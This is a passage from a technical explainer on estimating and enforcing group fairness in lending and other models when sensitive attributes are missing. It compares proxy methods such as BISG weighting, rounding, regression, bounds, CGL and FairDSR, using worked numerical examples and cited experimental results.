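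### When errors depend on the decision

If the proxy's errors are related to the decision, the measured gap can take almost any value at the same accuracy. In each row of this table, the proxy is right for 80% of the people in each group, and the true gap is still 20 points.

| Whom the proxy mislabels | Approval rate, label 1 | Approval rate, label 2 | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of each group | 57.1% | 45.5% | 11.7 |
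| Only refused people in group 1 and approved people in group 2 | 78.6% | 18.2% | 60.4 |
| Only approved people in group 1 and refused people in group 2 | 42.9% | 63.6% | −20.8 |

The last two rows are extreme cases, but proxies based on address tend to make the kind of error in the middle row. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income neighbourhood contains 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. A proxy that labels everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood gives rates of 100% and 0%, because it counts the 30 approved applicants from the disadvantaged group as advantaged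 and the 30 rejected applicants from the advantaged group as disadvantaged.

In their other example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group in the richer neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% respectively in the poorer one. The advantaged group still has a 10-point lead overall because more of its members live in the richer neighbourhood, but the gap measured with the proxy is 46 points.

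### Rounding and weighting

Methods such as BISG produce probabilities, and the lender has to decide how to use them. It can round, which means assigning each person to the likeliest group, or only to a group whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%, and leaving everyone else out. Alternatively, it can weight. A person with an 80% probability of belonging to group 2 then counts as 0.8 of a person in group 2 and 0.2 of a person in group 1. The weighted approval rate of group g is

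(sum of the probabilities of g among approved people) / (sum of the probabilities of g among all people)

Chen and colleagues derived the error of each method in very large samples, assuming that the probabilities themselves are correct. With two groups, the error in the weighted rate of group g is

− average of Cov(belongs to g, approved, given the proxy information) / Pr(g)

The covariance is positive when members of g have a higher approval rate than other people with the same surname and address. If this is true of the advantaged group throughout the data, weighting understates its approval rate, overstates the other group's and so understates the gap. If people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group, the covariance is zero and weighting gives the correct gap.

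For rounding, the formula of Chen and colleagues simplifies to

w(g) × D(g) − m(g) × E(g)

where

- w(g) is the share of people labelled g who belong to the other group
- D(g) is the approval rate of these wrongly included people minus that of the correctly labelled members of g
- m(g) is the share of group g to whom the proxy does not give the label g
- E(g) is the approval rate of these missed people minus that of the correctly labelled members of g

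In the neighbourhood where the lender approves everyone, the wrongly included people have the same approval rate as the rest, so D is zero for the advantaged group. The proxy misses 30% of this group, and the lender refuses all of them, so E is −100 points. The error is 0.3 × 100 = 30 points, which raises the group's measured approval rate from 70% to 100%.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the racial make-up of each census tract as a proxy. Rounding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Earlier mortgage studies also found that rounded BISG overestimated disparities, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that such estimates are highly sensitive to the threshold. In Chen and colleagues'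 data, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The lowest threshold gave the smallest error, but they warn that this was because two opposing errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen elsewhere.

LinkedIn uses BISG probabilities rather than assigned categories in its fairness measurements. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) cites research in which assigning categories led to more error, but using probabilities can also be less accurate. In the lender's case, suppose everyone labelled group 1 has an 85.7% probability of belonging to that group, and everyone labelled group 2 has a 72.7% probability of belonging to theirs. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the weighted approval rates are 54.8% and 47.8%. The resulting gap of 7.0 points is further from the true gap than the 11.7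 points from assigning categories.

Multiple imputation has the same weakness if the analyst draws groups from surname and address alone. The draws don't use the decision, so on average they reproduce the weighted estimate. To avoid this, the analyst has to include the decision among the imputation model's predictors, and needs some rows with both a decision and a recorded group to fit the model.

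Weighting works better when the auditor can see the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that if the proxy uses all the features that determine a model's decision, people with identical proxy information always get the same decision. The covariance is then zero, and weighting gives the correct demographic parity gap as long as the probabilities are correct. BISG uses surname and address but not income or credit history, so it leaves out features that determine a typical lending model's decisions.

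### Using surnames to recover the gap

McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. If so, any variation in approval by surname among similar people in the same area must be due to race. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), uses this variation to estimate the gap.

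*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) uses a simpler version, an ordinary regression of decisions on group probabilities. In the lender's case, the probability of belonging to group 1 is 85.7% under one label and 27.3% under the other. This difference of 58.4 points comes with a difference of 11.7 points in approval rates. At the same rate, a change in probability from 0 to 100% would correspond to a difference of 20 points in approval, which is the true gap.

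This calculation reverses the shrinkage, so it gives badly wrong results when the proxy information affects the decision directly. The table shows the gaps, in points, that all three methods give for the lender and the two neighbourhood examples.

| Case | True gap | Rounding | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, errors unrelated to decision | 20 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 20 |
| Decision depends only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
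| Lender favours the disadvantaged group in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |

The analyst would notice the problem here because a gap above 100 points is impossible. If neighbourhood had a weaker effect, the estimate could be wrong but believable. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which the regression worked when a lender added a fee based on race but failed when the fee depended on the area's average income. They therefore suggest calculating the probabilities from surname alone, although this makes the estimates less precise. BIRDiE can instead account for location in its model of the outcome.

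In North Carolina's voter file, the true gap in Democratic registration between white and Black voters was 54.6 percentage points. McCartan and colleagues estimated it at 24.1 points with the most popular existing BISG method and at 48.5 points with BIRDiE, which reduced the error by 80%.

Fisher and colleagues, of the fair-lending software vendor Stratyfy, tested their approach on partly synthetic data based on Los Angeles mortgage applications. They estimated Black applicants' approval rate as a percentage of white applicants' rate. The typical error fell from 10.6 points with weighting to 2.2 with their method. However, they also replaced the standard group shares with ones that varied by income, so the improvement did not come from the regression alone.

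The assumption about surnames fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name. It can also fail when a racial category is too broad. For example, if Asian applicants named Gupta have higher incomes than other Asian applicants, their surname predicts approval even within the census's Asian category. McCartan and colleagues provide a way to correct for this using extra information about names and ethnic groups.

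### What two separate datasets can establish

Weighting and regression each depend on an assumption that the lender usually cannot check. The lender's dataset contains decisions and proxy information, and a second dataset, from the census or another source, contains proxy information and groups. Neither shows both the group and the decision for the same person. Kallus and colleagues proved that even unlimited data of these two kinds would leave a range of possible gaps unless the proxy information perfectly predicts either the group or the decision.

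They calculated this range exactly. Among people with the same proxy information, let a be the share whom the lender approved and b the share who belong to group 1. The share who are both approved and in group 1 must then lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Adding these limits over all values of the proxy information gives the lowest and highest possible approval rates for each group.

For our lender, suppose the second dataset correctly shows how many members of each group the 80% proxy puts under each label. Of the 5,600 people labelled group 1, the lender approved 3,200. The 800 wrongly labelled people could all have been approved or all refused, so between 2,400 and 3,200 of the approved people belong to group 1. Another 1,200 members of group 1 are under the other label, and any number of them could have been approved. Group 1's approval rate is therefore between 40% and 73%.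 Group 2's rate would be 70% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the gap could be anything from 30 points in favour of group 2 to 53 points in favour of group 1.

A proxy that was right 98% of the time in each group, again with errors unrelated to the decision, would narrow this range to 15–23 points. This would show that group 1 had a higher approval rate, without any assumption about who was mislabelled.

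Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, so the data could not show whether any disparity existed. The ranges were much narrower in their study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race closely.

Bounds of this kind can also certify that a gap is small. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) used a model's decisions and the error rates of an attribute classifier to derive the largest possible gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The developer may not know how the classifier's errors divide between people with positive and negative true outcomes, so the bounds allow for the worst division. They hold if the classifier is accurate enough that,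 among people with the same inferred group and true outcome, its errors outnumber neither the positive nor the negative decisions. The developer can check this condition without knowing anyone's true group, which is an advantage over the assumptions behind weighting and regression.

Bharti and colleagues then adjusted the model's decisions to make the worst case as small as possible. They tested this on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their classifier predicted sex from the image with a 2.3% error rate. The adjustment lowered the guaranteed upper limit on the gap in true-positive rates from about 10 points to 6.

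The more obvious correction, equalising the rates between the inferred groups, minimises the worst-case gap only if the classifier makes equal numbers of errors in each direction. In one simulation, where the classifier was wrong for 4% of people and always in the same direction, this correction made the worst-case gap in false-positive rates larger than with no correction. On the X-rays, though, it produced a smaller true gap than the method of Bharti and colleagues, so their method's better guarantee does not always mean a fairer model.

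### The most accurate classifier may not give the best estimate

Awasthi and colleagues trained a model to predict income on the Adult dataset and measured its equal opportunity gap between men and women, which was 11.5 points. To test how well different attribute classifiers could measure this gap, they then estimated it with seven classifiers that inferred gender from other features. Four of these classifiers appear below.

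| Attribute classifier | Gender correct | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression on marital status, occupation and relationship | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate of the seven classifiers gave the estimate closest to the true gap, while the support vector machine's estimate was nearly twice the true gap. This shows that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between similar classifiers. Because the results cover only one income model and the accuracies are close together, they do not establish that less accurate classifiers are generally better.

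The shrinkage factor offers a partial explanation. Suppose two groups are the same size and a classifier assigns 20% of people to the wrong group. If its error rate is the same in both groups, the factor is 0.60 and a 20-point gap is measured as 12 points. If it mislabels 40% of group 1 and nobody in group 2, the factor is 0.71 and the gap is measured as 14.3 points. In the second case, everyone labelled group 1 belongs to it, so that group's measured rate is correct. Awasthi and colleagues proved that for equal-sized groups and a fixed number of errors, the gap shrinks least when the errors are divided as unevenly as possible between the groups. The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decision. Unrelated errors can only shrink a gap, so the estimates in the table that exceed the true gap show that this assumption did not hold on Adult.

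### Adding a few true labels

The lender could use even a small number of people whose group is recorded to estimate the proxy's shrinkage factor, then divide the measured gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers. Their model predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and a separate classifier inferred nationality from the player's name. The true gap averaged 14 points. The table shows the average error of four estimates of this gap.

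| Estimate | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Inferred nationality, no correction | 8.3 |
| 100 players with known nationality, used alone | 8.4 |
| Inferred nationality, corrected with the 100 known players | 5.4 |
| Inferred nationality, corrected with 250 known players | 4.6 |

With 100 known players, the combination was more accurate than either source alone. Names were a suitable proxy here because a player's name should have little to do with the wage prediction once nationality and actual wage are known. On Adult, where the errors were related to the decision, the corrected estimate was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

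Awasthi and colleagues therefore proposed a more general method that also measures how often the proxy is wrong among people who received a positive decision. It collects true group labels for the people about whom the classifier is least certain. On the Adult dataset, it reached an accurate estimate with far fewer true labels than random selection needed.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) takes a related approach to missing outcomes rather than missing groups. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes it as combining labelled and unlabelled data through calibrated imputation. A lender with missing groups could use a simple version of this approach. Suppose it learns the true groups of a random sample of applicants, and the gap in this sample is 21 points with the true groups and 12.5 with the inferred ones. Adding the 8.5-point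 difference to the 11.7 points measured across all 10,000 applicants gives an estimate of 20.2. This correction needs no assumption about how the proxy's errors relate to decisions, because their effect on the gap is estimated directly from the sample.

The sample has to be random, or the lender must know each person's chance of being in it. People who volunteered their group may differ from everyone else in how often the proxy mislabels them and how often the lender approves them. A correction based only on volunteers could carry the bias of complete-case analysis into an estimate that appears to cover every applicant.

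## Training a fair model on inferred groups

A lender that has inferred the missing groups can also train on them. It fits an attribute classifier to the rows where the group is recorded and uses the predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest. It then trains the repayment model on all the rows, with a fairness term that treats recorded and inferred groups alike. This works with almost any fairness method and keeps every row. But the fairness term closes the gap between groups as defined by the recorded and inferred labels, so a gap between the true groups may remain.

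### When fairness carries over to the true groups

When the group classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's decisions within each true group, the gap between the inferred groups equals the gap between the true groups multiplied by the shrinkage factor, so closing one closes the other. Even a rather inaccurate classifier is then good enough for training.

However, training can break this condition. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) derives a formula that links the two gaps using how often the classifier is wrong among people who receive each decision. Those error rates change as training changes the decisions. The repayment model also tends to use the same features as the classifier, so it can satisfy the fairness term by treating mislabelled people differently from the rest of their group.

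*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can be perfectly fair across people's most likely groups and still be unfair across their true groups. The paper's counterexample (for Proposition 3) amounts to the following case, with 100 people in each group and repayment scores between 0 and 1.

| Original score | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Inferred group |
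|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 60 | 2 |
| Above 0.75 | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The classifier is right for 180 of the 200 people. The most accurate model that gives both inferred groups the same spread of scores adds 0.3 to the score of everyone labelled group 1 and subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone labelled group 2. Both groups' scores then run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8.

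Suppose the lender approves everyone whose new score is above 0.55. It approves 40 of the 80 people labelled group 1 and 60 of the 120 labelled group 2, which is 50% of each. But the 60 approved people labelled group 2 are the ones with original scores above 0.75, and 20 of them belong to group 1. The true approval rates are therefore 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2.

Without a fairness term, approving the 100 highest scores would have approved 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Training on inferred groups has cut this 60-point gap to 20 points, but group 1 now has the higher approval rate.

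Proposition 3 also applies when a lender's rule is fair with applicants' true groups but the lender has to use inferred groups. In a second example, such a rule gives 50% of each group a score above 0.625 when it uses true groups, but 25% of one group and 50% of the other when it uses inferred groups. Generali Lince and colleagues tried this substitution on data about violent crime in American communities, and it balanced accuracy and fairness less well than methods designed for unknown groups.

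### Using probabilities instead of labels

The fairness term would have measured the 20-point gap if it had used group probabilities. A person with an original score above 0.75 has a one-in-three chance of belonging to group 1, so the 60 approved people in this range would count as 20 members of group 1 and 40 of group 2. This gives the correct approval rates of 60% and 40%.

*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends weighting from measuring gaps to training. For demographic parity, the probabilities must still take into account all the features the model uses. For differences in error rates, group and outcome must also be unrelated among people with the same features. This condition would fail if one group repaid more often than the other among otherwise identical applicants.

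It is hard to learn a correct probability for every combination of features, so Diana and colleagues require only a weaker property, multiaccuracy. For demographic parity, the probabilities must add up to the right number of group members within every set of people that a candidate model might approve. The labels in the counterexample fail this test because they place 40 members of group 1 among the approved people when there are 60. Probabilities can pass it even when the features reveal little about any one person's group. The rows with a recorded group must still represent the rows without one, or the probabilities will be wrong for the people whose group is missing.

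### Confidence-based Group Label assignment

Many fairness methods accept only a definite label for each person. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, designed Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL) for this case. It keeps the classifier's confident predictions and replaces the others with random labels:

1. Split the recorded rows, using 80% for training and 20% for validation.
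2. Train the attribute classifier on the training rows. For each person, it gives a probability for every group, and the highest of these is its confidence.
3. Choose the confidence threshold that best separates right predictions from wrong ones in the validation rows. The score to maximise is the number of right predictions above the threshold plus the number of wrong predictions at or below it.
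4. Give each unrecorded person the predicted group if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, draw a group at random from the group shares among people with the same outcome.

The developer then trains the chosen fairness method on the completed data.

Suppose the validation set has 1,000 people and the classifier is right about 810 of them. Keeping every prediction gives a score of 810. Now suppose 200 people fall below a threshold, and the classifier is wrong about 110 of them. The score is then the 720 right predictions above the threshold plus the 110 wrong ones below it, or 830. The threshold is worth using because the classifier is wrong about most of the people below it.

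This rule is less useful when there are only two groups. A well-calibrated classifier choosing between two groups is right at least half the time at any level of confidence, so the rule would keep nearly every prediction. With four groups, the most likely group may have a probability of only 35%.

### Why a random label removes a person from the fairness term

Of the lender's 6,000 applicants who would repay, 4,000 belong to group 1 and 2,000 to group 2. Suppose CGL assigns random group labels to 600 of them, on average placing 400 in group 1 and 200 in group 2. If the model approves all 600, they add 10 percentage points to each group's true-positive rate (400/4,000 and 200/2,000). If it refuses them all, they add nothing to either rate. The equal opportunity gap is the same in both cases, so the choice doesn't change the fairness term, though these applicants still count in the prediction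 loss.

More generally, a person with features x and outcome y affects the gap in proportion to

Pr(group 1 given x and y) / Pr(group 1 given y) − Pr(group 2 given x and y) / Pr(group 2 given y)

Drawing the label from the group shares given the outcome makes both fractions equal to 1, so the difference is zero.

If two groups are the same size, someone with a 60% probability of belonging to group 1 should have an influence of 0.6/0.5 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.4. A pseudo-label raises this to 2 and a random label lowers it to 0, so the random label is much closer. Jung and colleagues prove that with an ideal classifier, the random label is the better approximation up to a certain probability, which is 75% for equal groups. A fairness method that accepts probabilities does not need the random step, because counting the person as 0.6 of group 1 and 0.4 of group 2 gives exactly 0.4.

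Random labels also dilute the measured gap. If half the people in each group have random labels, a 15-point gap among the others appears as 7.5 points in the completed data, so the developer may have to give the fairness term more weight. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because training uses smooth substitutes for the gap.

### How CGL compares with simpler choices

Jung and colleagues compared CGL with three alternatives: training only on recorded rows, giving every unrecorded person a random label, and keeping every pseudo-label. In the main test, a model sorted the faces in UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 photographs, into three age bands, with four ethnic groups as the sensitive attribute. The fairness method, MFD, penalises differences between the model's internal representations of the groups. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in points, here the largest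 difference in accuracy between any two groups within any age band. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Training labels | Gap, 80% recorded | Gap, 50% recorded | Gap, 25% recorded | Gap, 10% recorded | Accuracy, 10% recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 26.25 | 26.75 | 32.50 | 36.00 | 73.92% |
| Random | 25.50 | 29.25 | 36.50 | 37.25 | 82.04% |
| Pseudo-labels | 25.75 | 27.50 | 32.75 | 35.75 | 79.17% |
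| CGL | 24.50 | 24.25 | 26.25 | 27.25 | 82.15% |

With every true group label, the gap was 24.00 points and accuracy was 81.15%. When only 10% of the labels were available, CGL was 8.23 points more accurate than training on only the labelled photographs, and its gap was 8.75 points smaller. Most of the accuracy gain probably came from keeping the other 90% of the photographs, since training with random labels was nearly as accurate. The smaller gap is better evidence for CGL, because training with random labels or pseudo-labels also used every photograph but left gaps of about 36 to 37 points.

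CGL's advantage over pseudo-labels depended on the fairness method. With 10% of labels, FairHSIC left a gap of 33.5 points using pseudo-labels and 32.5 using CGL, while LBC left gaps of 36.5 and 34.0. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Training on recorded rows alone gave gaps of 42.0 points with FairHSIC and 42.5 with LBC, which is worse than the gap of about 39 points for an unconstrained model trained on every photograph.

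Jung and colleagues also built an artificial classifier that had the same accuracy as theirs but replaced the wrong predictions with random groups. Training on its labels gave a much smaller gap than training on ordinary pseudo-labels. Both classifiers made a similar number of errors, so the harm seems to come from errors that follow a pattern, as in the counterexample.

Training only on rows with a recorded sensitive attribute can be enough when there are many of them. On CelebA, with blond hair as the outcome and gender as the sensitive attribute, well over 10,000 photographs had a recorded gender even when only 10% of the gender labels were kept. Training on these alone gave a gap of 5.8 points, compared with 7.2 for CGL and 26.7 for random labels, though it was 2 points less accurate than CGL. With 1% of the gender labels, the gap was 15.6 points for recorded rows alone and 10.8 for CGL.

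COMPAS, which has about 5,000 defendants after preparation, was a clearer exception. With 10% of the race labels, MFD had a gap of 7.2 points when trained on recorded rows alone, 13.6 with CGL, 15.6 with pseudo-labels and 18.4 with random labels. However, training on only about 500 people made the models less accurate. FairHSIC's accuracy was 59.0% on recorded rows and 63.6% with CGL. A model may have a small gap simply because it has learned little about who reoffends. Jung and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest gap among models that reached a minimum accuracy, or the most accurate model if none did, so they did not compare the methods at equal accuracy.

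### Adding photographs that have no group labels

CGL can also use outside data that has outcome labels but no group labels. Jung and colleagues trained an attribute classifier on all 20,813 of UTKFace's training photographs and used it to assign groups to 73,377 more from FairFace, another collection of faces. They kept FairFace's age labels and ignored its ethnicity labels. They tested all four models in the table on UTKFace.

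| Training data and method | Accuracy | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, unconstrained | 80.29% | 20.17 | 39.00 |
| UTKFace, MFD | 83.46% | 16.67 | 25.00 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, unconstrained | 81.15% | 15.67 | 24.00 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, MFD with CGL | 84.38% | 13.00 | 19.50 |

The extra photographs narrowed the largest gap by 15 points without any fairness term, about as much as MFD did on the original data. FairFace is balanced across demographic groups, which probably helped. MFD with CGL then reduced the gap by another 4.5 points and raised accuracy. The table has no results for ordinary pseudo-labels on the new photographs, so it doesn't show how much the random labels contributed.

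Jung and colleagues warn that CGL may do worse when the people whose group is recorded differ from those whose group is not. A classifier can make confident but wrong predictions about people unlike those it was trained on, and CGL would keep those predictions.

### FairDSR

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, put more effort into measuring uncertainty. Their method, FairDSR, trains two copies of an attribute classifier, called the student and the teacher:

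1. The student learns to predict group from the recorded rows.
2. The teacher keeps a running average of the student's weights. At each update, its new weights are 99% of its old ones plus 1% of the student's. This makes its predictions steadier than those of a network at any single moment in training.
3. The teacher predicts each person's group several times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. This is called dropout.
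4. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for people whose group the teacher is fairly certain about, including people with no recorded group.

A person's uncertainty is the entropy of the teacher's average prediction:

u = −[p(1) ln p(1) + p(2) ln p(2)]

Here p(1) and p(2) are the average probabilities of the two groups. Suppose five predictions give group 1 probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.65. The average is 0.70 and the uncertainty is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69. If all five predictions were near 0.96, the uncertainty would be 0.17.

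The developer can use these values in three ways:

- **FairDSR (certain)** drops everyone whose uncertainty is above a threshold and trains a fair model on the rest.
- **FairDSR (weighted)** keeps everyone but gives people with more certain groups more weight in the fairness constraint.
- **FairDSR (uncertain)** keeps only the people above the threshold and trains on them with no fairness constraint.

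The certain variant goes further than CGL because the model also can't learn to predict the outcome from the people it drops. The best threshold also varied widely between datasets. It was 0.30 on Adult, which keeps people whose most likely group has a probability of at least 91%, and 0.66 on a law school dataset, which lowers that minimum to 63%.

### How predictable the group is, and how unequal the model is

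The uncertain variant assumes that a model can't easily treat groups differently if its inputs don't reveal which group each person belongs to. To test this, Kenfack and colleagues compared the attribute classifier's uncertainty with an unconstrained model's demographic parity gap on five datasets. They used race as the sensitive attribute on COMPAS and gender on the other four.

| Dataset | Average uncertainty | Group predicted correctly | Demographic parity gap (points) |
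|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.15 | 85% | 18 |
| CelebA | 0.21 | 83% | 17 |
| COMPAS | 0.39 | 72% | 28 |
| New Adult (2018 census data) | 0.42 | 68% | 6 |
| Law school | 0.66 | 55% | 1.4 |

The gap was generally smaller where the group was harder to predict, but COMPAS had the largest gap with only moderate predictability. This is possible because predictability only sets an upper limit on the gap. One way to guess people's groups is to put everyone a model approves in group 1 and everyone it refuses in group 2. If the groups are the same size, this guess is right for a share (1 + gap)/2 of people. The gap therefore can't be larger than 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible attribute classifier. An accuracy of 72% would allow a gap of up to 44 points, and an accuracy of 55% would allow up to 10. The groups in these datasets differ in size, so these figures are only a rough guide.

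Kenfack and colleagues also trained unconstrained models on different parts of Adult. They used conformal prediction, which gives each person a set of possible groups guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 95%. They counted a person's group as certain if the set contained exactly one group.

| People used for training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
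| Everyone | 82% | 8 |
| Certain group only | 84% | 12.3 |
| Uncertain group only | 77% | 0.9 |

The gap almost vanished in the last row, but this may be easy to achieve on Adult. About 76% of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap. Adult also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals their gender, so the people whose gender is uncertain are probably mostly unmarried people, few of whom have high incomes. A model trained on them may have learned to predict high incomes very rarely.

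### People who do not clearly fit a group

Discarding or ignoring people whose group is uncertain can leave a gap between groups even if the model is fair to everyone else. In the counterexample above, these are the 60 people with scores over 0.75. Suppose a lender leaves them out and equalises approval among the rest, accepting 25% of each group (20 of the 80 remaining people in group 1 and 15 of the 60 in group 2). If it then approves all 60 high scorers, the overall approval rates are 40% for group 1 and 55% for group 2. The model cannot tell which group a high scorer belongs to, but group 2 has twice as many of them, so approving them all favours group 2.

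The certain variant of FairDSR carries a further risk because its model learns nothing about repayment from the people it drops. Kenfack and colleagues found that attribute classifiers were less certain about members of under-represented groups, and that stricter thresholds could make the remaining data more unbalanced. They judged that enough people from these groups remained but still warned of possible disparate impact. The weighted variant and CGL are safer in this respect because they keep everyone in the prediction loss. On Adult, the weighted variant was also more accurate than the certain one (84.6% against 83.0%) but had a larger demographic parity gap (3.2 points against 0.7).

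Low confidence can come from the photograph rather than from a person falling between groups. In UTKFace, Jung and colleagues found that the photographs with the least certain predictions tended to have poor image quality, unusual lighting or an odd angle. A better photograph might resolve such a case, but it would not help someone of mixed heritage whom the classifier has to put in a single category.

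The experiments provide little evidence about how these methods treat people whose group is uncertain, including those who describe themselves in ways that the classifier has no category for. Jung and colleagues removed everyone labelled "Others" from UTKFace and kept only four ethnic groups from FairFace, while FairDSR assumes two groups throughout. A developer who adopts either method would need to check accuracy and approval rates separately for people with uncertain groups.

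## Learning the outcome and the group together in one model

Multi-task learning combines the attribute classifier and the fair model in one neural network, instead of training them one after the other on the same features. A shared encoder turns each person's features into a list of numbers, called a representation. An outcome head uses the representation to predict whether the person will repay, and a group head uses it to predict the person's group. Some of what the encoder learns for one prediction may help with the other, which matters most when few people's groups are recorded.

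### The joint objective

Training minimises

outcome loss + μ × group loss + λ × fairness term

The outcome loss is an average over everyone whose outcome is known. The group loss, which measures how badly the group head predicts, is an average over only the people whose group is recorded. The fairness term can still cover everyone, because the group head supplies probabilities for people whose group is missing. The developer sets the weights μ (mu) and λ.

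The usual loss for one prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the head gave the correct answer. Suppose an applicant repaid but left the group question blank, and the outcome head gave repayment a probability of 80%. The applicant adds 0.22 to the total outcome loss and nothing to the group loss. If the applicant had reported group 2, and the group head had given group 2 a probability of 40%, the applicant would also have added 0.92 to the group loss.

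### Helping and adversarial heads

A group head can make the encoder's representation carry either more or less information about group. With a helping head, training changes the encoder's weights to lower the group loss, so if raising a weight would lower that loss, training raises it, and the representation carries more information about group. An adversarial head also learns to predict group as well as it can, but the developer reverses the sign of the gradient it sends back to the encoder. Training therefore lowers that same weight, which removes information about group from the representation.

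A helping head can fill in missing group labels so that a fairness term can act on whichever gap the developer chooses. An adversarial head needs no fairness term, because if the representation contains no information about group, any decision based on it has a demographic parity gap of zero. The basic adversarial head is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants equal opportunity and expects the groups to repay at different rates.

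In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used an adversarial head in FairTFM, a model that trains once on artificial datasets and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining. To test whether the head had removed group information, they trained separate classifiers to predict gender, race or age from Alabama census data. The classifiers' average AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.783 with the raw features, 0.746 with the representation from a similar model without the adversarial head, and 0.542 with FairTFM at its strongest setting. At a milder setting, the AUC for predicting income was 0.805, compared with 0.834 for the raw features, so most of the useful information remained. Across 120 census tasks, FairTFM's fairness gaps were 32–75% smaller than those of the strongest ordinary model of this type, and its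 accuracy was 2–11% lower.

Every artificial example used to train FairTFM had a known group. An adversarial head gives weaker protection when the group is recorded for only a few examples. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-FairVAE* that such a head learns too little to detect group information, so the encoder gets no useful signal for removing it. A developer who sees the head fail to predict the group could wrongly conclude that the encoder has removed the information.

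Semi-FairVAE trains two models, each with a head that predicts the group. One model learns a representation that helps its head, while the other learns adversarially to make its head's task harder. A penalty discourages overlap between the two representations. For people with no recorded group, training also pushes the adversarial head's predictions towards equal probabilities for all groups. The final predictions use only the adversarial model's representation.

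*FairSplit* divides the representation in a similar way, but uses a measure of statistical dependence instead of group heads. With every gender label available on CelebA, removing the part that absorbs gender information widened the demographic parity gap from 18.3 to 26.6 points and barely changed precision. Group information seems easier to remove from one part of a representation when another part can hold it.

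Another method for data with few group labels is FairGNN, which is designed for networks. It estimates the missing group labels and trains its adversary on both the recorded and the estimated ones. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that its theoretical guarantee requires an accurate estimator, so the method is unsuitable when too many group labels are missing.

### Lowering the fairness term without changing a decision

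Using the auxiliary head's group predictions in the fairness term creates a different problem, because training can then lower the term by changing either the decisions or the predicted groups.

Suppose 100 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2 left the group question blank, and the model approves 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. If the group head predicts everyone's group correctly, the measured gap is 20 points. Now suppose it mislabels 10 approved people from group 1 as group 2 and 10 refused people from group 2 as group 1. Each predicted group still has 100 people, but now 50 of each are approved. The measured gap falls to zero, although the decisions and the true gap of 20 points haven't changed. The 20 errors add nothing to the group loss, because none of these people has a recorded group.

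Training moves towards such guesses unless the developer prevents it. Let q be a person's probability of belonging to group 1 and d the model's probability of approving them. Let p(1) and p(2) be the weighted approval rates of the two groups, and n(1) and n(2) their expected sizes. If group 1 has the higher rate, the gap changes at these rates as q or d increases:

- for q: (d − p(1)) / n(1) + (d − p(2)) / n(2)
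- for d: q / n(1) − (1 − q) / n(2)

In the example, the first expression is 0.4/100 + 0.6/100 = 0.01 for an approved person and −0.01 for a refused one. Moving an approved person out of group 1, or a refused person into it, therefore reduces the measured gap by about 1 point, and twenty such moves remove the full 20-point gap.

### Stopping the gradient

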